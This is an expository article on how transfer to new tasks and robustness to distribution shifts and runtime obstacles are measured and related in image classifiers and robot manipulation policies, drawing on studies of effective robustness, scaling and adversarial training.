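# Transfer to new tasks and robustness to unexpected obstacles: how the two are related in learning systems and animals

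## Two abilities and how each is measured

Task transfer is the use of what a system has learned on some tasks to do a different one, with little or no further training. Robustness is the ability to keep up performance on the same task when conditions differ from those of training. Machines need both to work outside the laboratory, and animals need both to put old skills to new uses and to get home when a branch has fallen across the path. Researchers often call both generalisation, which Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, loosely defines as the ability to handle situations or tasks unlike those met before. Whether a system that has one ability tends to have the other depends a good deal on how researchers measure each.

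A robot arm might learn, from many demonstrations in one kitchen, to take a mug from the counter and put it on a shelf. The rule it has learned for choosing its next action from what it has observed is called a policy. Loading the mug into the dishwasher is a different task, and if the arm manages it without long retraining, it has transferred its skill. Changes in circumstances test robustness when the task stays the same, such as when the owner replaces the ceiling light with a dim yellow lamp or someone slides a cereal box into the arm's path while it is reaching.

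A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use. The lamp is a static shift, which stays the same throughout the task. The box is a runtime obstacle, a change or blockage that arises during the task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a set of simulated tabletop tests for robot policies, defines both precisely. A task there consists of an instruction, a configuration of the environment and a test for success, and a shift changes the conditions but not the objective or the success test. The experimenter fixes a static shift before the policy's first action. A runtime change occurs at some moment *t* and may depend on everything that has happened up to *t*, as when the box appears once the gripper gets within a hand's breadth of the shelf.

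A policy that succeeds when a shift is present from the start may still fail when the same shift occurs partway through the task. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) moved a simulated camera by the same amount either before the robot's first action or as the gripper neared its target, on the same 1,000 cases. The policy X-VLA solved 68.2% of the cases with the camera in its usual place, 1.3% when the camera moved before the first action, and 12.4% when it moved partway through. Getting close to the target under the usual view evidently helped. But across the three policies in this experiment, there were 84 cases that a policy solved both with the usual view and with the changed view from the start, yet failed when the change came partway through.

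The line between a new task and an old task in new conditions is partly a convention. Suppose the owner swaps the mug for a wide bowl and says "put the bowl on the shelf". *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies a new object of this sort as a change in what the robot sees, the instruction and the required movement at once. An experimenter who defines success as "the mug is on the shelf" will count the bowl trial as transfer, while one who defines it as "the object named is on the shelf" will count the same footage as robustness.

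### Scoring transfer

Experimenters measure transfer by testing a system on tasks held out of training. Zero-shot success is the share of attempts that succeed when the system has had no examples of the new task. Few-shot success is the share that succeed after a handful of examples, usually learned through fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model.

Measuring transfer with a few-shot score requires a baseline. Jaquier, Welle and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer learning in robotics*, define the aim of transfer as better performance on the target task using knowledge from the source, which implies a comparison with a system that lacks that knowledge. Suppose the mug-trained arm gets 20 demonstrations of dishwasher loading and then succeeds in 60% of trials, while an untrained arm with the same 20 demonstrations succeeds in 25%. The earlier training raised the success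 rate by 35 percentage points. If the mug-trained arm had succeeded in only 15% of trials, it would have shown negative transfer, meaning that the earlier training made its performance worse. Jaquier and colleagues think a humanoid robot learning to kick a ball would gain little from the experience of a two-armed machine that moves boxes, and might even do worse because of it.

Chollet distinguishes situations new to the system from situations new to both the system and its developers. If engineers knew that a robot arm would be tested on a dishwasher, they may have chosen the gripper, demonstrations and camera angle with racks in mind, and the arm's zero-shot success is then partly due to their preparation. He therefore asks for test tasks unknown to both, and objects to published collections of many tasks because developers can practise for them. A public benchmark with a fixed task list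 has trouble meeting this standard for long.

### Scoring robustness

The obvious measures of robustness, accuracy under shift or a robot's success rate, are misleading. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two hypothetical models. Model A labels 80% of familiar pictures correctly and 75% of shifted ones, while model B labels 90% and 76% correctly. B is one point more accurate on shifted pictures, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for A.

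Their remedy is effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what the system's accuracy on familiar data would predict:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the familiar test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model that scores x on the familiar test. Taori and colleagues found β by plotting ordinary models' two accuracies against each other on the logit scale, ln(x/(1 − x)), and fitting a straight line. This scale stretches the ends of the range, so a step from 98% to 99% is larger than one from 50% to 51%.

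Suppose the line has slope 1 and intercept −0.56. It then predicts that an ordinary model scoring 75% before the shift will score 63% under it. This is consistent with the 12-point drop that *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports for most models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, when they are tested on a re-collected version of its test set. The line also predicts about 70% under shift for an ordinary model at 80%, and about 84% for one at 90%. Model A, at 75%, has an effective robustness of +5 points, and Model B, at 76%, has −8.

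The formula removes the benefit of simply being a better classifier. Training on more pictures of the same kind moves a model along the line and leaves ρ unchanged. However, a change to the training can raise ρ while making the model worse on both tests, so Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, the difference in shifted accuracy between the altered model and the original. Models trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test of neighbouring video frames, but relative robustness on that test averaged −8.5 points for models of one common design. The usual formula also assumes a single familiar test set, so *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) calls it "single-ID" (one in-distribution set). When two models learned from different collections,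 it is unclear which pictures are the familiar ones.

Runtime obstacles require different scores, because two arms may be in quite different positions when the box appears. Zhang and colleagues run each episode twice, with and without the event, using identical actions up to that point. They report the drop in success rate and the share of previously solved episodes that the event turns into failures. Of fourteen policies, SmolVLA solved only 26.1% of episodes undisturbed, so it had few successes to lose. Its drop was the smallest, 11.0 points, but it lost the largest share of its successes, 56.1%. MolmoAct2 solved 80.3% undisturbed and lost 20.8% of its successes, but its drop was 13.4 points, so the drops alone would make SmolVLA look more robust.

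Recovery rate measures how often a policy can finish a task after something has gone wrong. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replays a recorded sequence of actions until, say, the mug lies on its side, then hands control to the policy with the original instruction. The recovery success rate is the fraction of trials in which the policy finishes the task, averaged over all scenarios. A policy named UnifoLM succeeded in 98.83% of trials from ordinary starting positions and 48.00% from these failed states. Another, π0.5, went from 94.17% to 64.40%. These figures depend partly on selection, since *RoboRecover* kept only scenarios that four reference policies solved in between 2 and 18 of 20 trials. Selection less easily explains why UnifoLM did better than π0.5 from ordinary starting positions but worse in recovery. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) has a related score, recovery degradation,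 which compares a policy's performance before and after its first serious deviation.

Another measure is recovery time, which *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) defines as the interval between a disturbance and the first moment when the policy's intended action comes back within 1.5 standard deviations of the undisturbed path at the same phase of the task. The median excludes some runs, including those that fail within half a second of the disturbance, so a policy that recovers rarely but quickly could still have a short median recovery time. The definition also favors policies that return to the old path. An arm that took a different route around the cereal box might shelve the mug and still be counted as slow to recover.

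### One scale or several dimensions

Chollet places the two abilities on a single scale. The lowest level is no generalisation, as in a noughts-and-crosses program that has worked through every position. The second is robustness, or local generalisation, which is the ability to handle new examples of a known task, or of a well-defined set of tasks, after dense practice on similar examples. An image classifier that can tell cats from dogs in new photographs has this ability. The third is flexibility, or broad generalisation, which covers a wide category of related tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the makers could not have foreseen. His example is a household robot that can walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee. The highest level is extreme generalisation, which means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything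 met before. Chollet calls this generality when the tasks span the range of human experience.

In the mug example, the yellow lamp falls under robustness if the training data included plenty of odd lighting, and the dishwasher falls under flexibility. The cereal box also counts as flexibility if nobody foresaw it, although the task has not changed. Chollet's "robustness" is thus narrower than both the everyday sense and the sense defined above, because it covers only disturbances that somebody anticipated. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, draws a similar distinction with more levels, running from new samples and new populations through new domains, tasks and kinds of input to broad understanding. He groups the lower levels as stability and the middle ones as knowledge transfer. He also suggests that methods for adapting a model to a new domain might help with the easier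 problem of a new sample, which makes sense if the levels differ only in degree.

If transfer and robustness lie on one scale, a system that can load a dishwasher after training on shelves should also cope with a change of lamp. If they are separate dimensions, a system can have much of one and none of the other. Jaquier and colleagues describe a robot's situation by the robot, the task and the environment. Task transfer changes the task but not the environment, and domain transfer does the reverse. Neither is a stage on the way to the other, and both can happen at once. Gao and colleagues classify changes by whether they alter the image, the instruction or the movement an expert would make. A new lamp alters only the image. A box in the way from the start alters the image and the movement. An order to use a dishwasher already in view alters the instruction and the movement. Gao and colleagues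 define a visual change by what the camera shows at the start, so a box that appears later does not fit neatly, and Li and colleagues argue that recovery is a distinct dimension of evaluation.

Generality can be measured without settling this dispute. One method arranges tasks by difficulty *h* and plots the share an agent solves at each level. The agent's capability Ψ is the area under the curve, and H is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. The spread is √(Ψ(2H − Ψ)), and generality is one divided by the spread. A robot arm that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond has Ψ = 5, H = 2.5 and a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite. An arm that solves half the tasks at every level up to 10 also has Ψ = 5, but H = 5 and the spread is 5, so its generality is only 0.2. It scores lower because it fails some easy tasks. The result depends on the difficulty scale,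 and it doesn't show whether a failure came from an unfamiliar task or from a change in the surroundings, such as a new lamp.

### How the two could be linked

Suppose someone tests fifty robot arms and finds that those good with the dishwasher also cope well with the lamp and the box. Both abilities may have a common cause, such as varied practice in five hundred kitchens, without either ability contributing to the other. Taori and colleagues address a similar problem by treating accuracy on familiar data as a confounder, since it predicts accuracy under shift almost perfectly among ordinary image classifiers.

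One ability may also produce the other. A robot arm that can take on new goals could set itself a small one, such as pushing a cereal box aside, and so use transfer to get past an obstacle. Robustness could in turn help with transfer, since an arm whose grasp works in any light can use that grasp for a new task in a dim corner, such as loading the dishwasher.

The correlation between transfer and robustness may also come from how they are tested. A dishwasher in a dim corner tests an arm on a new task and in new conditions at once, so a failure there could come from either. An arm can also score well on both abilities without having either. In trials that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes, policies kept making the trained grasp after the experimenters had removed the object. An arm that only replays one motion will pass every lighting test, because the right motion is the same in any light, and it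 will pass a "new" task whose motion matches the old one.

The two abilities may trade off, because practice time is limited and hours spent on one shelf under a thousand different lamps are not spent on dishwashers. They may also be independent, if dodging the box depends mostly on fast sensing and the dishwasher task mostly on understanding the instruction.

A correlation among finished systems cannot show which of these explanations is right, but experiments that change one thing at a time can help. If variety of kitchens is the common cause, adding kitchens should raise both scores, while improving the arm's handling of light in another way should not raise its dishwasher score. If the test is at fault, the correlation should shrink when the dishwasher trials use the original lighting and require a motion the arm has never made.

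## Scale and variety of training as a common cause

In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues at Google (2020) scored 39 image classifiers on 23 measures of robustness and 19 new tasks. They believed they were the first to measure both robustness and transfer in the same set of models. Every classifier could sort photographs into ImageNet's categories, but some had trained only on ImageNet, while others had also learned from far larger collections of photographs or from unlabelled video. They grouped the classifiers into 12 families by design and training method.

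The robustness measures came from several collections of pictures. ImageNet-C adds 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five strengths, to the original test pictures. ObjectNet consists of new photographs of objects in odd poses and cluttered scenes. Two sets of video frames also had a strict score, which counts a frame as right only if the classifier correctly labels that frame, the ten before it and the ten after it.

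The group measured transfer with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, a set of 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. They fine-tuned every classifier on each task and recorded its median accuracy over three runs. Some tasks use ordinary photographs, much like those in ImageNet, and others use medical or satellite images. The tasks least like ImageNet mostly use synthetic scenes in which the classifier has to work out the geometric layout.

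### The correlation and what remains of it

Across the 39 models, those with higher average robustness tended to transfer better on average, with a correlation of 0.73. However, ImageNet accuracy predicted transfer at least as well. When Djolonga and colleagues subtracted each model's ImageNet accuracy from its average robustness, the remainder had a correlation of only 0.12 with transfer.

Four hypothetical models show how a third factor can produce this pattern. Two are weak, with 70% accuracy on ImageNet, and two are strong, with 80%. Each loses about 20 points under shift and about 10 on new tasks, but quirks of the model also raise or lower both resulting scores by 3 points. The quirks that affect robustness are unrelated to those that affect transfer.

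| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy under shift (%) | Accuracy on new tasks (%) | Shift minus ImageNet (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 70 | 53 | 63 | −17 |
| X | 70 | 47 | 57 | −23 |
| Y | 80 | 63 | 67 | −17 |
| Z | 80 | 57 | 73 | −23 |

Accuracy under shift and accuracy on new tasks correlate at 0.74 here because the strong models do better on both. The last column has exactly zero correlation with accuracy on new tasks. The more robust model transfers better in the weak pair but worse in the strong pair.

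The real figure of 0.12 is rough. Even if the 39 models were independent, its 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.4, and models from the same family are not independent. Subtraction is also a crude correction because it assumes that each extra point on ImageNet brings one extra point under shift. If it brought 1.2 points, the four invented models would show a leftover correlation of 0.27, even though their quirks would still be unrelated.

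Subtracting ImageNet accuracy can remove much of what transfer and robustness share. For example, learning to recognise a cup by its shape may raise a model's accuracy on ImageNet, on shifted pictures and on new tasks alike. A low remainder therefore means that whatever the two abilities have in common mostly shows up in ordinary accuracy too, not that they have no mechanism in common.

The correlation also depended on how far the new task was from ImageNet. No robustness measure predicted transfer to the medical, satellite and layout tasks well, and ImageNet accuracy was the best predictor for the layout tasks. Some families of models had reasonable ImageNet and robustness scores but transferred less well. Djolonga and colleagues suggest that the cause may be design details that have little to do with robustness, such as batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using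 statistics of the pictures it is processing together. Models that rescale their signals separately for each picture transfer better.

### Accuracy on a line

It would help to know why ImageNet accuracy predicts robustness so well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and made the same kind of plot as Taori and colleagues, but for a wider range of shifts. They replaced the logit scale with the similar probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

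On many shifts the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a re-collected test set. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, the re-collected ImageNet test, it accounted for 99.6%. The line also held when artificial fog was added to the pictures, and when satellite photographs came from later years than the training set. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding similar ones in the training set, lay on the same line as modern networks. Training a model for longer, or varying its share of the CIFAR-10 training pictures from 1% to 80%, moved it along the line but not off it.

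Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of how such lines arise. A classifier has to tell two classes apart, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. Each picture is a list of *d* numbers, and the pictures of class *y* scatter around the point *y*μ with noise of size σ in every direction. The classifier multiplies the numbers by a list of weights θ, adds up the results and chooses the class by the sign of the total. On the probit scale its accuracy is

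m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

which is the distance from the centre of a class to the classifier's boundary, in units of noise. Now a shift multiplies μ by α, pushes it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the noise by γ. The accuracy under shift, again on the probit scale, becomes

m′ = (α/γ)·m + (β/γσ)·(θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

The last term depends on how closely the random push aligns with the classifier's weights. With thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, leaving a straight line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 75% accuracy on familiar data gets 68% under shift, one with 90% gets 82%, and one with 99% gets 95%.

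The proof covers only linear classifiers, though nearest neighbours and another nonlinear method followed the same line in simulations. It also requires the weights to be unrelated to the direction of the shift. A model that has trained on other data may have learned something about that direction, and can then end up above the line. The theory therefore allows that varied training could help in a way that more of the same training cannot. For example, a robot arm that has practised under a hundred lamps has learned something about yellow light that more practice under one lamp would not have taught it.

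Experiments with models first trained on ImageNet partly support this. When Miller and colleagues fine-tuned such models to identify animals in wildlife-camera photographs, the relation between accuracy on the familiar and shifted tests followed a different trend from that of models trained on the wildlife pictures alone. The shifted test used cameras in new places, with new angles and lighting, and they conjecture that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints had prepared the models for this. On satellite pictures, which all look straight down, earlier training on ImageNet raised accuracy on both tests but left the models on the same trend line. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2022) reports that effective robustness grows with the size, diversity and difficulty of the earlier training data, although it disappears by the end of fine-tuning.

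Miller and colleagues cite earlier work by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, who found that a model's ImageNet accuracy also has a linear relationship with its accuracy on a new task after fine-tuning. If accuracy under shift and accuracy on new tasks both rise with ImageNet accuracy, then transfer and robustness will rise together in any group of models that differ widely in ImageNet accuracy. On this account, a model that is good at one is good at the other because it is a better image classifier overall, and the correlation of 0.73 needs no further explanation.

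### More data and larger networks

The argument from general competence does little to explain where that competence comes from. Djolonga and colleagues tested two likely sources, the amount of training data and the size of the network, by varying each separately. They trained a large network, ResNet-101x3, on subsets of ImageNet-21K, a collection of 13 million pictures, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet and measured its errors on the shifted tests.

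Increasing training from 1 million pictures and 112,000 steps to 13 million pictures and 1.12 million steps cut errors on shifted pictures by 20 to 30%. This is a relative cut, so a model that mislabelled 50 of every 100 shifted pictures would now mislabel 35 to 40. Replacing ResNet-50, a standard network, with a larger one cut errors by 5 to 20%. The gains appeared on all the shifted tests, though they were smallest on one of the video collections. Data and training time had to grow together. With fewer than the full 13 million pictures, training for 1.12 million steps gave worse results than training for 457,000, probably because the network began to memorise its training set.

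These runs measured only robustness. For the effect of scale on transfer, Djolonga and colleagues rely on earlier studies, which found large gains from bigger networks and more data. Together, the results are consistent with a common cause, since increasing scale improves both transfer and robustness. They don't separate the effect of quantity from that of variety, because adding pictures from a broad collection also adds more kinds of scene.

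The scaling results also cast some doubt on the idea that ImageNet accuracy captures everything the two abilities share. Djolonga and colleagues report that scale improved transfer and robustness a great deal but ImageNet accuracy only slightly. If so, scale is a common cause that ImageNet accuracy only partly reflects, and transfer and robustness should remain somewhat correlated after accounting for ImageNet accuracy. They may, since the interval for that correlation extends to 0.4. Design differences that affect only one of the abilities could also have hidden the correlation among 39 such different models.

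SI-SCORE, a set of artificial pictures, was built to find out what the extra data had taught the networks. Its 611,608 pictures were made by pasting 614 objects from 62 categories onto 867 natural backgrounds and varying the objects' size, position and angle. Networks trained on little data did much better when the object was near the centre than when it was elsewhere. With more data, their accuracy became more even across positions, angles and sizes, and the larger network improved more. The improvement for size was greatest for objects that covered 10 to 20% of the picture.

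Varied training data could make a network more robust. If the network has seen cups in every corner of a picture, moving a cup should affect it less. The same training could also help with a new task that depends on recognising cups. But a task that depends on locating the cup may need the information about position that the network has learned to ignore, which may be one reason why robustness was such a poor predictor of transfer to the layout tasks.

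Some gains in robustness did not come from the scale of training. Training and test pictures are usually cropped differently, so objects appear at different sizes in the two. Djolonga and colleagues chose a better resolution for the test pictures and fine-tuned the networks to match. This barely changed accuracy on ImageNet, but it often raised it substantially on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that earlier networks had mislabelled. The change corrected one mismatch without making the network a better classifier in general, and there is no obvious reason why it should help with a new task.

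### Shifts that break the line

On some shifts, accuracy on familiar data does not predict accuracy on the new data, even among models that do very well on familiar data. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in slides of breast cancer tissue and tested them on slides from a new hospital, which stained and photographed its samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

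On CIFAR-10, the line also fit poorly under random noise, accounting for only 44% of the variation when each pixel received its own independent noise. When Miller and colleagues instead used noise whose pixels varied together in the same way as those of the original pictures, the figure rose to 93%. This agrees with their theory, in which a straight line appears if the shift rescales the existing scatter of the data and can disappear if the shift changes the shape of that scatter.

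A line relating a model's accuracy on familiar pictures to its accuracy on unfamiliar ones may hide failures. Classifiers often rely on shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the right answer in training but may not do so elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, and so labels any animal on grass a cow. As a model learns this shortcut better, its accuracy rises on familiar pictures and falls on pictures of camels on grass.

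Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched well-known robustness tests for pictures of this kind. Their method looks for the subset of shifted pictures on which models' accuracy has the most negative correlation with their accuracy on familiar data. In one test, models judge whether a chest X-ray from a new hospital system shows any abnormality. The correlation was 0.86 for all 71,433 X-rays. On a subset of 55,000, more than three quarters of the total, it was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar X-rays tended to do worse on these. The patients affected included those with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs.

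The same happened on a smaller scale with wildlife cameras. The correlation was 0.89 on the full test set from a new location and −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 pictures, about 16% of the total. The subset included half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the other pictures resembled the training set, with bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight.

A search for subsets of pictures with a negative correlation will tend to find some, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues took precautions. They selected the pictures with one group of models and checked the correlation on another. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the pictures that most models got wrong showed almost none, so the method was not just collecting difficult pictures. The size of the subsets varied a good deal. In a test that moves from photographs, paintings and cartoons to sketches, the largest subset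 with a clear negative correlation had only 250 of 3,929 pictures.

If general competence includes skill at using shortcuts, it cannot be a reliable source of robustness. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) show that when a shift can reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut, accuracy before and after the shift should not have a strong positive correlation. Most popular tests do show this correlation, so Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these tests are unsuitable for measuring reliance on shortcuts. The correlation is almost perfect for ImageNet-V2, one of the tests that Djolonga and colleagues used. The robustness scores Djolonga and colleagues report may therefore reflect general competence partly because their tests contained few shifts that make shortcuts fail.

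### Mild and strong shifts

The strength of a shift matters as well as its type. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) made eleven versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, from clean images at level 0 to very noisy ones at level 10. They trained models on levels 0 and 1, then selected those that did best at level 4. They compared a small network with about 0.37 million adjustable parameters to ResNet-50, which has about 25 million. They used ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to help with shifts, such as VREx, which penalises a model for doing better in one training condition than in another.

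| Network and training | Accuracy at level 4 (%) | At level 5 (%) | At level 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| Small network, VREx | 90.1 | 74.3 | 53.4 |
| ResNet-50, VREx | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |

Under ordinary training, the small network dropped 30 points when the noise increased by one more step. Some of that drop comes from choosing the models that happened to do best at level 4, but this selection is unlikely to explain most of it. The larger network tolerated more noise, then dropped by almost as much at the next step. Greater size did not always help, since VREx beat ordinary training on the small network but did far worse on ResNet-50. Li, Hong and colleagues examined which parts of the pictures the models used and found that ordinary training had favoured small local details of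 the digits, which predict the right answer very well until the noise wipes them out.

Training on a strong shift made models robust to every milder version in some experiments, but in others it had little effect or made performance under mild shifts worse. A robustness score at one strength is therefore a poor guide to other strengths, and an average over several strengths can hide a sudden collapse in performance. Two models with the same average may respond quite differently to a noisier camera, yet a correlation between that average and transfer would count them as equally robust.

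### Evidence from larger and newer models

The models of 2020 are small and narrow by current standards. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the test of Djolonga and colleagues on large vision or vision-language models, measuring transfer and robustness in the same models and accounting for accuracy on familiar data. Newer evidence covers parts of the question.

The closest thing to a repeat is the slightly older *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023), which compared pretrained networks on classification, object detection, image retrieval and shifted tests in more than 1,500 training runs. The networks included CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, and others that learned from pictures without labels. Performance was strongly correlated across tasks, including between ordinary classification and classification under shift. Networks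 trained on labelled pictures came out ahead, largely because they had seen more data. When the amount of data was similar, networks trained without labels did better. These results support scale as a common cause in a more varied set of models, but general competence would produce a strong correlation between raw scores anyway.

*Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines how fine-tuning on one visual task changes performance on others. In Qwen-2.5-VL, a family of models that take both pictures and text, larger models gained more on average from training on a different task. The experiment did not test robustness, so it does not show whether the larger models also coped better with pictures unlike those they were trained on.

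Robustness has become harder to measure in very large models. A sketch of a dog is unfamiliar to a classifier trained only on photographs, but a dataset gathered from the whole web probably contains plenty of sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that web-scale training sets may already include the kinds of picture that the tests treat as unfamiliar, so a model can look robust because it trained on similar pictures. Tests of transfer have the same problem, since a task that the experimenters call new may have been in the training set under another name.

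Some evidence also suggests that scale can produce transfer without robustness on the new task. Li, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on several tasks unlike those in the models' earlier training. The models reached high and sometimes nearly perfect accuracy on familiar data. But when the pictures changed in a way that was rare in CLIP's earlier training, even a mild change caused a disproportionate drop in accuracy compared with models trained from scratch. Further training on pictures changed in that way made the models considerably more robust in general. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) also found, in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, that a large pretraining set does not guarantee robustness after fine-tuning.

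## Features that carry over, and what fine-tuning costs

An image classifier turns pixels into a long list of numbers, called features, that reflect such things as edges, textures and the curve of a handle. Its last layer gives each feature a weight, adds up the results and picks a label. To use the network for a new task, one can freeze the features and train only a new last layer, or fine-tune the whole network, including the features. If the same features serve several tasks and also remain useful when conditions change, they would link transfer to robustness. Some researchers have tested this link by making a network more robust and measuring whether it transferred better. Others have transferred a network to a new task and measured how much robustness it had left.

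### Training against the worst small change

Most work on the first question considers only a narrow kind of robustness, to adversarial perturbations. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial perturbation as a worst-case small change to an input, crafted to fool a particular classifier. Such a change exists for virtually any picture that a network labels correctly, and people often cannot see it. Random noise has to be very strong to fool the same network, because the boundary between two labels, such as "cup" and "bowl", is far from a given picture in most directions and very close in only a few, and random noise almost never points in those few.

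Adversarial training exposes the network to these changes while it learns. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Adversarial training replaces each picture *x* with its worst neighbour:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here *y* is the correct label, δ is the change to the picture and ε is the largest size allowed for δ. For each picture, the training program calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, then nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change exceeds ε, the program shrinks it. After repeating these steps a few times, the program adjusts the network's weights so that the altered picture gets the original label.

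Suppose an object's outline measures +2 for every cup and −2 for every bowl, while its glaze measures +0.1 for cups and −0.1 for bowls. A network that used only glaze would label the training pictures as well as one that used only outline. But if each measurement can change by up to ε = 0.5, a cup's glaze can fall from +0.1 to −0.4, while its outline can fall only from +2 to +1.5. The glaze network would then mislabel every cup, so adversarial training pushes a network towards using outline.

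Adversarial training could be expected to hurt transfer, because it makes networks considerably less accurate on ImageNet, and among ordinary networks lower ImageNet accuracy goes with worse transfer. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested this on 12 image classification tasks in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They trained four network designs on ImageNet, each in an ordinary version and in adversarial versions with different values of ε. They transferred every network by training a new last layer on frozen features and, separately, by fine-tuning the whole network. They chose the best ε for each task with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another, so that lucky runs would not inflate the results.

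| New task | New last layer, ordinary (%) | New last layer, adversarial (%) | Whole network, ordinary (%) | Whole network, adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
| Cars | 44.54 | 51.35 | 91.37 | 91.37 |
| Aircraft | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Food | 65.73 | 69.32 | 88.61 | 89.10 |
| Pets | 91.92 | 92.08 | 94.43 | 94.36 |

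With frozen features, the adversarially trained networks did better on all 12 tasks, by 5.2 points on average, though more than half of the total gain came from the two CIFAR tasks. When the whole network was fine-tuned, the average gain shrank to 0.8 points, and the ordinary networks were ahead on two tasks by less than 0.2 points. Adversarially trained networks were also better starting points for detecting objects and tracing their outlines.

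Salman and colleagues argue that accuracy and robustness affect transfer separately, so adversarial training has opposing effects because it raises robustness and lowers accuracy. When they held ε at 3 and varied the network design, ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41.03% to 66.12%, and CIFAR-10 accuracy rose with it almost linearly, from 95.99% to 98.67% (R² = 0.97, against 0.79 for ordinary networks). So more accurate networks still transfer better when robustness is equal. One design also shows the effect of robustness, since adversarial training cut its ImageNet accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78% but raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 96.08% to 97.27%.

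This seems to disagree with Djolonga and colleagues, who found almost no correlation between robustness and transfer across their models after subtracting ImageNet accuracy. But they compared finished models that differed in many ways, whereas Salman and colleagues deliberately changed the training. Salman and colleagues also measured insensitivity to tiny, worst-case changes, while Djolonga and colleagues measured robustness to changes such as new cameras or odd poses. In the comparison by Taori and colleagues, adversarial training often left models less accurate on shifted video frames than the original models. Salman and colleagues' result therefore links transfer to one kind of robustness, which may not help much with a yellow lamp.

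### When ignoring something helps

A network is invariant to a change in its input if its features stay the same when the change is applied. Adversarial training makes networks approximately invariant to small changes of any kind. One hypothesis, which Salman and colleagues take from earlier work, is that this makes the features more like those people use, because people also ignore such changes. Some evidence for this is that the original picture can be roughly reconstructed from the features of an adversarially trained network, which does not work well with ordinary networks. Features that retain a picture's visible content should suit more tasks than features that retain only faint cues for ImageNet's categories. Still, Salman and colleagues call the reason for the better transfer an open problem.

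Some invariances help transfer more than others. Salman and colleagues found that networks trained on pictures with textures altered so that they no longer predicted the label transferred worse than adversarially trained networks on every task where they compared the two. In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) examined which invariances matter. They pasted photographs of 61 objects onto natural backgrounds, taking both from SI-SCORE, and altered the objects in up to 18 ways, including rotation, blur and inverted colours. They trained a network to recognise 30 objects under three kinds of alteration, then froze its features and trained a new last layer to recognise a different set of 30 objects under either the same three kinds of alteration or three entirely different ones.

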